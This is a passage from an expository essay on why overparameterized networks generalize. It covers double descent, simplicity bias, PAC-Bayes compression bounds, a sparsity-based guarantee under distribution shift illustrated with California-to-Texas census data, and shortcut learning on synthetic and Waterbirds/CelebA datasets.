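where the sum runs over the m inputs and ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, a model that averages the labels of the k most similar training examples gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so p = n/k. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest hundred uses 100. Past the peaks in Belkin and colleagues' experiments, p stops rising and in many cases falls. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against it, they got the classical U-shaped curve.

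They deliberately left out deep networks, whose predictions are not obviously weighted sums of training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, partly fill this gap. They approximate each small training step as linear, which makes the trained network's predictions a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term from its starting weights. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguish cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters on the training images kept rising with network size, but on new images it fell past the interpolation threshold. This is good evidence that a bigger network can compute a simpler function on new inputs. It does not establish that the same is true of the deep networks in use today, since the double-descent test used only one hidden layer and the calculation would probably take too much computation for very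 large networks.

The reply therefore defends the classical curve by no longer using parameter count to measure complexity. Removing weights from a network could increase its effective number of parameters on new data.

### Simple functions from a large class

If a large network can fit anything, something must lead training to a function that predicts well. Many researchers now favor the explanation that training has a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to settle on simple functions among those that fit. In *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin links double descent to smoothness, and his guiding principle is to select the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. A larger class of functions can only help with this, because it contains every function in the smaller class and may contain a smoother one that also fits.

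Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this behavior is neither new nor specific to neural networks, and reproduces it with polynomials. The method uses a polynomial of high degree and adds to the training loss a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁵ is penalized 16,384 times as heavily as an equal one on x. Training then uses the high powers only if they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalized one of degree 15 on three problems and many sample sizes, and the penalized polynomial always did at least as well as the others. A similar polynomial of degree 150 could also fit pure noise exactly, which reproduces the result with random labels.

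Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. The penalty allows the complicated functions that a restriction to degree 2 would rule out, but leads to them only when simpler ones don't fit the data. Wilson also reports evidence that larger networks have a stronger bias of this kind, to the point that a trained network with more parameters can compress to a smaller size than one with fewer. The reason is still partly unknown. One suggestion is that, as a network grows, a larger share of the parameter settings that fit the training data also generalize.

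Small weights are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with the smallest possible weights and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the size of the weights, a measure of the solution's complexity, rose from about 220 to 390.

### Changing the strength of the bias

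Earlier studies found that networks favor simple functions, but they could not vary this bias much, so another property might have caused the good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of their study of seven binary digits.

A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so one can write it as a string of 128 digits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and estimated each function's prior probability, P(f), as the share of draws for which the network computed it. They measured a function's complexity, K, using a Lempel-Ziv method, which is based on how many new patterns turn up as one reads the string from left to right. K is low for a string that only repeats "01" and high for a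 random string.

The ten-layer network used tanh, an S-shaped curve, as its nonlinear function. In such a network, the bias depends on σ, the spread of the random starting weights. Differences between similar inputs shrink from layer to layer if σ is small (the ordered regime), but if σ is large they grow until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs (the chaotic regime). Mingard and colleagues mainly compared σ = 1, where the bias resembles that of the more common ReLU networks, with σ = 8, well into the chaotic regime.

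Both networks were trained on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer mistakes. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did badly. The chaotic network typically learned functions more complex than the target.

Even the chaotic network is biased toward simplicity, being about 10^25 times as likely to produce one of the simplest functions as an average one, but this is not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the prior probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to give a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. This is roughly what happens with σ = 1. If the probability fell only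 as 2^(−K/2), complexity 100 would be about a trillion times as likely as complexity 20, and training would nearly always find a complicated function that fits.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity, which amounts to shrinking the model class. One learner picked at random among the remaining functions that fit the training data. As the limit rose beyond the complexity of the target, this learner's error grew steadily, much as the classical bound for finite classes suggests, while the error of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed. **A strong enough bias toward simple functions can therefore replace a small model class**, at least when the target is simple.

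No bias helps on every target. As in the no-free-lunch argument, every possible labeling of the unseen inputs has an opposite, so the ordered network, the chaotic network and the random learner all have an average error of 50% over all possible functions. The ordered network does much better on simple functions, but these are so rare that its error on a typical complex function is barely higher as a result.

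The same pattern appeared on real images, though the evidence is less complete. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that a larger σ made predictions worse. When they randomized 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. These systems were too big for the full calculation. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ = 1, so the experiments do not show how much bias would be too much.

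### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such biases may exist but argue that an "explanatory gap" remains. The classical theorems concern model classes, whereas the newer accounts call a single function simple because it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. They think that, without a comparable theorem for such functions, calling them simple makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an application of a familiar principle. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this criticism, since the bias helped only when the target was simple by the same measure.

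The choice of measure is another difficulty. The Lempel-Ziv measure requires the 128 inputs to be listed in some order. If the 64 inputs that begin with 0 come first, the function "copy the first digit" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is very simple. If the inputs are in a random order, the same function's string looks random. Mingard and colleagues say that other measures give similar results, so their findings do not depend on Lempel-Ziv in particular. But every measure involves a choice like this, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice is part of the assumption that needs defending.

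This difficulty does not undermine the experiments, because the prior P(f) depends on the network and its starting weights, not on how anyone describes functions. One could even define the length of a function's description as −log₂ P(f), treating the network as the description language. The network would then favor short descriptions by definition, but calling this bias "simplicity" would not explain why the functions people want it to learn have short descriptions in that language.

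### Bounds from compression

A possible exception to the lack of a theorem is the family of bounds for a single compressible network, called PAC-Bayes compression bounds. Wilson gives the simplest version, in which the user assigns each function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

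where n is the number of training examples. The proof resembles the one for finite classes, except that it divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the functions in proportion to their prior probability instead of equally. If the user fixes a compression method in advance and gives a function with a compressed file of b bits a prior of about 2^(−b), the bound becomes tighter as the file gets smaller.

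The small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is then about 19, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. Reducing it to 0.1 would require compressing the network to about 1,440 bits. Full PAC-Bayes bounds are less demanding because they apply to a distribution over similar networks instead of a single one. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi and colleagues found that networks trained on structured data compress much further than previously known. According to Wilson, they showed that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

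Unlike the classical bounds, these can give different results for true and random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorized them almost certainly can't be compressed below that size. The square root is then about 1.07, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the tightness of such bounds depends on an assumption about the task. That reply applies here too, since Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) adds two technical criticisms. First, the complexity term in Lotfi and colleagues' bound stays almost flat as the training set grows, although the difficulty of a learning problem should change with the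 amount of data. Second, a bound that becomes tight by accepting many training errors in the compressed network may measure how good the compression is more than how well the original network generalizes.

The bounds seem to me stronger than Sterkenburg and colleagues allow as a guarantee, but weaker than Lotfi and colleagues suggest as an explanation.

These guarantees hold whether or not the data is simple. They apply to any network that has been compressed to a small file and still makes few training errors, regardless of why the compression worked. But they only set an upper limit on error, so they do not show that the less compressible of two networks predicts worse, and they do not explain why compressible functions fit photographs at all. They also cover only new data from the same source as the training data, so a highly compressible network may still rely on a shortcut. They do not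 favor networks with fewer weights either, because, according to Wilson, a network with more weights may compress to a smaller file.

### Where the bias fits the data

One way to close the gap is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such general assumptions hard to accept. They also point out that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but this success is what needs explaining. And even if the laws of physics are simple, whether an image contains a cat may not be a simple function of its pixels.

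Another proposal is that more of the credit belongs to the people who decide what to measure, which categories to use and which examples to keep. CIFAR-10 fits this view well because its makers sorted small, same-sized images into ten familiar categories. Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that the view fits language models less well, since much of the models' training text comes from the internet with little curation.

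The most modest proposal is that the bias suits some domains and not others. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that real images have very specific statistical properties. These include correlations among many pixels at once and power-law scaling, which roughly means that the statistics change in a regular way as one zooms in or out. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on images because they are well suited to finding and using this structure. It is not clear that this bias should be called "simplicity". The proposal is less general than Occam's razor, but it is the easiest of the three to test, because it implies that the same bias should do worse on data with a different structure.

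Some evidence suggests that the usefulness of the simplicity bias depends on the task. In *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues trace the bias to the ReLU function that standard networks use. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's team concludes that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues' finding that a strong bias loses its advantage on complex targets.

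Jeffares and colleagues also studied the weakness on tables, comparing neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. On a dataset of house prices, the trees were more accurate on ordinary test data. As the share of unusual houses in the test set rose, the networks' error grew faster than the trees'. This experiment varied how unusual the inputs were but not how complex the target was, so it does not test Teney and colleagues' explanation. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the weights the models place on the training examples. In each small tree, these weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, even for a house unlike any in the training data, whereas the corresponding weights in a neural network have no such limit.

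## Sparse features and a model moved from California to Texas

The guarantees described so far apply only when new data come from the same source as the training data. Aaronson and colleagues extend Blumer's classical bound to some kinds of distribution shift. Their result concerns feature sparsity, not the number of weights. They start from a puzzle about color that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1946.

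### Grue

Suppose every emerald examined before some future time t is green. This seems to support the prediction that the next emerald will be green too. Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds not examined before t.

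Aaronson and colleagues treat grue as a rule that uses one input too many. Whether a thing is green depends only on its color, but whether it is grue also depends on the date. A preference for rules with fewer inputs therefore selects "green". The bad rule for cats and dogs has the same structure, with the corner pixel in place of the date.

Rudolf Carnap had made a similar proposal in 1947, to exclude predicates whose definitions refer to a particular time or place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives Goodman's answer, which uses a language whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen". Bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In that language, "green" has to be defined as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so the definition of "green" is the one that refers to a time. A reference to time is also not always a defect.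 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which works well in cosmology.

Goodman favored "green" over "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that a learner observes the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound, and they count inputs in terms of those features. Goodman's argument shows that this extra premise can't be derived from logic alone. It is plausible for a table whose columns an expert chose, but less so for raw pixels.

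### The theorem and its proof

Let n be the number of available inputs and Hₖ a class of rules that take k inputs. Ĥₖ is the class of rules that apply a rule from Hₖ to some k of the n inputs. D is the distribution of inputs in training, and D′ is their distribution in use. Feat(h) is the set of inputs that a rule h depends on.

Suppose the true rule f uses only k inputs, and a learner with enough examples finds a k-input rule h that gets them all right. Then, by the theorem, h will probably work in any setting where the inputs that f or h uses keep the same joint distribution, however the other inputs change.

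In symbols, there is a constant C such that if

m ≥ C · ((VCdim(Hₖ) + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over m training examples, every h in Ĥₖ that agrees with f on all of them satisfies

Pr[h(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε for x drawn from D′,

for every D′ that gives the inputs in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f) the same joint distribution as D does.

The proof has four steps:

1. There are at most n^k ways to choose k inputs, so Ĥₖ combines at most n^k classes, each with the VC dimension d of Hₖ.

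2. A combination of M such classes has a VC dimension of at most 4d + 10 ln M. To see why it can't be large, suppose the combination can label N points in all 2^N ways. At least one of the M classes must then produce 2^N/M of these labelings. But if N is much larger than d, a class with VC dimension d can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^N labelings, so M would have to be enormous. Setting M = n^k gives a limit of 4d + 10k ln n.

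3. By the classical theorem, with m examples, every consistent rule in Ĥₖ probably disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.

4. Neither h nor f uses any input outside A, so the inputs in A determine whether the two rules disagree. Those inputs have the same joint distribution under D and D′. The probability of disagreement is therefore the same too, and it is still at most ε.

Only the last step concerns distribution shift, and it follows almost immediately from the condition on A. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how often that condition holds.

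The earlier steps show that searching for the relevant inputs requires only a moderate number of extra examples. With k = 10 and n = 711, the term k ln n is about 66, and doubling the number of available inputs adds only about 7. Under the finite-class formula, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and 100 bits to describe each rule, a learner who knows which ten inputs matter needs about 1,480 examples. A learner who must find them among 711 inputs has about 8.5 × 10^21 possible sets to consider and needs about 2,490 examples. With 1,422 inputs, the learner needs about 2,630. These figures exclude computing time, and trying every set would be impossible in practice.

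### Why the learned rule's inputs matter

A learned rule can fail on new data even if the inputs of the true rule keep their distribution. Aaronson and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the true rule is f(x) = x₁, where every input is 0 or 1, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The rule h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂ then fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is 1 in every test example, h is always wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed. This is the grue puzzle in binary form, with x₁ for "green" and x₂ for "examined after t".

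The learned rule in this example is sparse, since it may use just two inputs out of thousands. Sparsity helps by keeping A small. If both rules use at most ten of 711 inputs, at most 20 inputs have to keep their joint distribution and at least 691 can change. But the theorem gives no guarantee if the shift affects one of those 20.

Requiring the fewest possible inputs would exclude the XOR rule but would not prevent every failure. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. The rule h(x) = x₂ then fits perfectly and is as sparse as the true rule. If the two inputs become independent in use, and each is still 1 half the time, h is wrong in half the cases. Only the relation between the inputs has changed, not the distribution of either one, which is why the theorem refers to the joint distribution.

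An engineer can list the inputs that a trained model uses and check whether they have shifted. The condition also covers the true rule's inputs, which are unknown, so nobody can check all of it this way. The guarantee can still hold when those inputs are unknown, but a user can't be sure that it applies.

The condition does not have to hold exactly. A more general version requires that, for some number r between 0 and 1, no event involving the inputs in A is more than 1/r times as likely in use as in training, ignoring events with a probability below ε in use. If r is 0.5, a mistake can become at most twice as common, so the learner has to get the training error down to ε/2, which takes roughly twice as many examples. In the XOR example, x₂ = 1 has probability 0 in training and 1 in use, so no positive r works and no number of examples is enough.

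### Predicting incomes in another state

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment with census data. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and made it sparse with *L1 regularization*. This adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

An example with one weight shows how the L1 penalty produces zeros. Suppose the data alone would set the weight to a, and moving it to w raises the loss by ½(w − a)². With a penalty of λ|w|, the best weight is exactly 0 whenever a lies between −λ and λ. Otherwise, the penalty moves the weight from a toward 0 by λ. With a squared penalty of ½λw², as in *ridge regression*, the best weight is a/(1 + λ), which is 0 only if a is 0. If λ is 0.5, the L1 penalty turns a weight of 0.3 into 0 and a weight of 2 into 1.5, while the squared penalty turns them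 into 0.2 and 1.33.

One could instead limit the number of nonzero weights directly. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, explain that this makes the optimization problem non-convex, so the best solution is generally much harder to find. Among penalties of this family, only L1 gives both zero weights and a convex problem.

Aaronson and colleagues used data from the 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, training on Californians and testing on Texans. They kept only the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They pooled 29 features from five standard prediction tasks and gave each category of each categorical feature its own column, which made 711 columns. Only 287 of these came from the ten features that the designers of the income task had chosen, and the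 rest were potential nuisances.

They trained models at 17 penalty strengths and repeated this for five random splits of the Californian data. The table shows some of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people above the threshold and its accuracy on people below it.

| Columns used (average) | Balanced accuracy, California validation | Balanced accuracy, Texas | Difference (points) |
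|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% | 0.73 |
| 42 | 86.29% | 85.44% | 0.85 |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% | 0.73 |
| 311 | 87.72% | 86.54% | 1.18 |
| 604 | 87.72% | 85.42% | 2.30 |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% | 4.78 |
| 701 | 87.65% | 79.00% | 8.65 |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% | 10.34 |

The models with about 102 and 702 columns did almost equally well on new Californians, but the denser one was 9.5 points worse in Texas. A standard check for overfitting would not have caught this, because even with 702 columns, training and validation accuracy in California differed by less than half a point. The sparser model was much more robust to distribution shift, but its generalization gap was hardly any smaller, so reduced overfitting, as usually measured, can't fully explain the robustness.

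However, increasing the number of columns from 8 to 102 raised accuracy by about five points in both states, and the difference between the states stayed below one point, so the results don't favor the sparsest models.

The number of columns also explains only part of the fall in Texas. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points between 102 columns and 604, but by 8.1 points between 604 and 702. In the last step, accuracy fell by 1.7 points although the average number of columns rose by only about one. The penalty became 20 times weaker in that step, which let the weights grow. An L1 penalty both removes inputs and shrinks the weights on those it keeps, and I suspect that the shrinking accounts for much of its benefit in Texas. A ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without removing inputs, would help separate the two effects, but the experiment varied only the L1 penalty.

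Choosing a model without using Texas data would have reduced accuracy there only slightly. The model with the highest validation accuracy in California used about 449 columns and scored 86.24% in Texas, about half a percentage point below the best model.

Aaronson and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as a test of their theorem. For each column they measured the total variation distance between California and Texas, which for a column of zeros and ones is the difference in the share of ones. The largest distance among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, where Texas accuracy began to fall. But a maximum tends to rise as columns are added in any order. Each distance also describes only one column, so the distances would miss a change like the one in the example where x₁ and x₂ stop being equal, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

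The theorem also assumes that a single rule gives the right labels in both places, and that the learner finds a rule that fits every training example. Neither assumption is realistic here, since the same job may pay more in one state than in the other, and no model got more than about 88% of the training data right. For such cases Aaronson and colleagues prove that the error in use is probably at most

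(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class has on the training distribution, and λ (now a different quantity from the penalty strength) is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves. If the best rule were wrong 12% of the time in both states, opt would be 0.12 and λ would be 0.24. The bound would then be above 36% even with perfect overlap, which is far worse than the errors in the table.

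The experiment tests a linear model on one task and one pair of states. It gives some reason to expect feature sparsity to help when a model moves to a new population, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

### Inputs that a network mixes

The number of inputs a model uses depends on how they are encoded. In the census data, occupation can be counted as one feature or as 30 columns, and a model that used only the ten features designed for the income task could use 287 columns. The problem is worse for neural networks, because the first layer mixes the inputs. An image network may respond to only a few weighted sums of its inputs and still depend on every pixel.

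Pruning weights usually doesn't change this. If the first layer has 512 units and an engineer removes 90% of its weights at random, each input still has about 51 connections. The network then has weight sparsity but not feature sparsity, and the theorem gives it no special guarantee.

Aaronson and colleagues respond by replacing sets of inputs with *subspaces*. In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. They define a *k-subspace junta* as a rule of the form

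f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a matrix that turns the n inputs into k weighted sums and g is a rule that uses only those sums. A sparse rule is the special case in which each sum contains a single input. The proof carries over almost unchanged. If the true rule uses a matrix W* and the learned rule uses W, the data must keep the same distribution when projected onto the subspace that the rows of both matrices span. They may change arbitrarily in every other direction.

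This removes the dependence on a particular list of inputs, but learning takes more data. The bound for sparse rules depends on the number of available inputs, n, only through its logarithm, while the VC dimension of subspace juntas can grow in proportion to n. For example, the class of rules that compare one of 711 inputs with a threshold has a VC dimension of at most about 74, and doubling n raises this limit by about 7. If the rules can instead compare any weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, the VC dimension is 712, and doubling n adds another 711.

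It can also be infinite. Let g(z) be 1 if the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 if it is even. This is a single fixed rule, so on its own it has VC dimension 0. But if points lie at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis, and the learner can choose the direction in which to measure them, that choice can store any list of labels, as α does in sin(αx). Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by restricting g to combinations of t polynomial conditions of degree at most ℓ, which covers networks with ReLU units. They then get a limit of

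2(kn + t·B) log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)),

where B is the number of ways to choose ℓ things from k + ℓ.

The new definition also fails to distinguish some models that differ in sparsity. Every linear classifier depends on a single weighted sum (apart from a fixed threshold), so all the models in the census experiment are equally simple as subspace juntas, including the one that did badly in Texas. For wide networks, the condition may allow little distribution shift. A first layer with 512 units can use a 512-dimensional subspace, and if the true rule also uses 512 dimensions, the joint distribution of as many as 1,024 combinations of inputs has to stay the same. The cropped CIFAR-10 images in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had only 2,352 numbers each. Aaronson and colleagues leave open how to find the relevant subspace efficiently.

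### Whether real problems are sparse

The theorem requires the true rule, or at least a good approximation to it, to use few inputs. Statisticians have long disagreed about how often this is true. In 2001 Trevor Hastie and colleagues coined the phrase "bet on sparsity" for the principle of assuming that it is. In a passage quoted by Gelman (2013), Robert Tibshirani reasons that L1 methods can estimate the weights efficiently if only a few are nonzero, but that no method can recover them without a lot of data per parameter if most are nonzero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, likewise say that recovering many weights from limited samples is hopeless unless the problem has additional structure.

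The bet gives a reason to try sparse methods, but it is not evidence that the world is sparse. It also concerns recovering the true weights, which isn't necessary for good predictions. Gelman, a statistician who works on social science, says that in his problems no weight is exactly zero, and that effects form a continuum instead of dividing into a few large ones and many tiny ones. For example, when surveys ask how many people of a certain kind someone knows, the answers vary with age, sex and location, and the effect of each depends on the others. Failing to recover a short list of causes does no harm if no such list exists. Gelman adds that strong regularization can prevent overfitting without setting any weight to zero. He still finds sparse models useful because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and less sensitive to the details of the regularization.

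Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested the assumption on six well-known economic datasets. An L1 penalty sets some weights to zero and shrinks the rest, but their linear model controls these two effects separately. Each predictor has a nonzero weight with probability q, and another setting controls how strongly the model shrinks the nonzero weights. They gave every value of q from 0 to 1 the same prior probability and used the data to infer which values were plausible.

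Only the data on murder rates in US states clearly favored a sparse model. The data on economic growth across countries, and on court rulings about government seizures of property, favored including all the predictors. The data on the average return on US stocks gave little evidence either way. The data on US industrial production and on the returns of individual firms fell in between. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 indicators, but the data did not identify which 30.

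That uncertainty matters for Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, because the shifts a model can tolerate depend on which inputs it uses. If several sparse models fit the data about equally well, choosing one also determines, perhaps by accident, which shifts the model will tolerate.

Giannone and colleagues also compared predictions on held-out data. Models limited to five or ten predictors generally did worse than an average over models of all sizes, except, again, on murder rates. In the tests on industrial production and stock returns, the models predicted later years from earlier ones, so these comparisons probably include some distribution shift. Predictions were usually even worse with the single best small model than with an average over many small models.

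L1 regularization can make a problem look sparser than it is, which is the "illusion of sparsity" in the subtitle of a study by Giannone and colleagues. They generated artificial datasets with 100 possible predictors and 200 observations. When all 100 predictors mattered, the *lasso* (linear regression with an L1 penalty) kept far too few of them, because each predictor had a small weight even though together they predicted a good deal. The lasso was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and the outcome was fairly predictable. So an engineer who gets a short list of inputs from an L1 method can't infer that the true rule uses only those inputs.

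The study's models are all linear, some of its datasets are small (one has 90 countries, another 68 years), and its method assumes that the nonzero weights follow a normal distribution. The method still recovered the true share of nonzero weights in simulations that broke this assumption. But it can classify a sparse problem as dense if many irrelevant predictors together approximate a few relevant ones. The results also don't show whether recognizing images or predicting text is sparse.

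Giannone and colleagues also address basis dependence. Any model becomes sparse if one can define new inputs after fitting it, so they ask only whether a model is sparse in the original variables. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem needs a similar restriction to favor sparse rules over dense ones. When the true rule depends on every original input, A contains all of them, and the theorem permits no distribution shift. A learner can still use a sparse approximation, but the approximation's error in the new setting becomes part of λ, which the learner can't determine from training data alone.

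## When the simplest rule is a shortcut

In the census experiment, the models with fewer inputs lost less accuracy in Texas. But the simplest rule that fits a training set can rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. The simplicity bias that helps large networks predict new examples from the same source can then make them less robust to distribution shift.

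### Digits and vehicles

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to test which of two features a network relies on when either would do. Each image has a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class the digit is 0 and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is 1 and the photograph shows a truck. The digits are easier to tell apart, but a standard network trained only on the photographs still reached 95.4% accuracy.

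Four standard image networks learned to classify the joined images perfectly. Shah and colleagues then shuffled the digits among the test images, so that only the photographs still carried information about the label. The networks' AUC, a measure of how well their scores separate the two classes, fell from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. Shuffling the photographs instead left the AUC at 1.00, so the networks were not using the photographs at all. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result with all ten digits and all ten kinds of picture. When the digit and the picture no longer matched, the network's answers agreed with the digit about 99% of the time.

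The preference these results show is not necessarily a mistake. Nothing in the training data indicates that the photograph is the half that matters, and an engineer who wanted a digit reader would call the same networks robust. The images are also artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers use such datasets because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition.

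Shah and colleagues define simplicity exactly for purely synthetic data. One feature is simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece because a single cut separates the two classes. A "7-slab" feature needs six pieces because the classes alternate across seven bands.

In one experiment, the simplest feature was also the least reliable. Each input had 49 seven-slab features that predicted the label perfectly and one linear feature that could predict it only 95% of the time. With 40,000 training examples, networks learned the slab features perfectly when the linear feature was absent, but relied only on the linear feature when it was present. In that case they fitted at least 98% of the training examples, partly by overfitting the noise, but got only about 94% or 95% of new ones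 right. The simplicity bias therefore increased the error even on new data from the same source.

Two common remedies did not help. The first was an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several independently trained networks. On synthetic data with a linear feature that predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, single networks were about 75% accurate, and so were ensembles of three, five and ten. Every network relied on the same feature, so they all made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help when all the features were equally simple, because different networks then relied on different features.

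The second was *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. On the joined images, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%. But the networks still didn't use the photographs, and their accuracy was about 50% when one half of each image was randomized. (The table with this figure labels the randomized half as CIFAR, but only randomized digits would fit the other results.) Adversarial training made the networks more robust to altered digits, but not to digits that no longer matched the label.

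Dropout and weight decay, two standard forms of regularization, made no difference either, but changing the starting weights did. A network that had learned to use slab features before the linear feature appeared in its training data still relied on them somewhat afterward.

### Large networks and rare groups

The bias in these experiments is toward simple functions, whatever the size of the network. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the number of parameters instead and found that smaller models relied less on a shortcut. This is the strongest evidence in this debate for preferring a small network.

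They used two image collections in which a shortcut works for most but not all training examples. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Blond men make up slightly less than 1% of the training images, so a model can use gender as a shortcut.

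The researchers measured *worst-group error*, the highest error rate on any combination of label and shortcut. Average error can hide failures on a small group. A model that mislabels every waterbird on land and nothing else has an average error of about 1% but a worst-group error of 100%.

They also reweighted the training loss to give every group the same total weight. An example from a group with 1% of the data then counts fifty times as much as one from a group with 50%. For CelebA they varied the width of a ten-layer convolutional network. For Waterbirds they varied the number of random features in a logistic regression that took its inputs from a fixed, pretrained network. The Waterbirds experiment therefore did not vary the size of a full network.

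| Dataset | Model size | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 (the smallest) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all the training data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Larger models had lower average error on both datasets, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have chosen the wrong model for the rare groups.

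Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by what a model has to memorize. A small model can't memorize the rare examples, and reweighting penalizes errors on them heavily, so the model learns to use the true feature. A large model can reach zero training error either by using the shortcut and memorizing the examples where it fails, or by using the true feature and memorizing the examples where that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. They hypothesize that training favors whichever solution requires less memorizing.

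In one of their simulations, the shortcut fails on 300 of 3,000 training examples. The true feature is noisy and points to the wrong label in about 16% of cases, or roughly 480 examples, so a model that relies on the shortcut has less to memorize. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When the groups are the same size, the shortcut fails on 1,500 examples, so relying on the true feature requires less memorizing. Larger models then did better on the worst group too.

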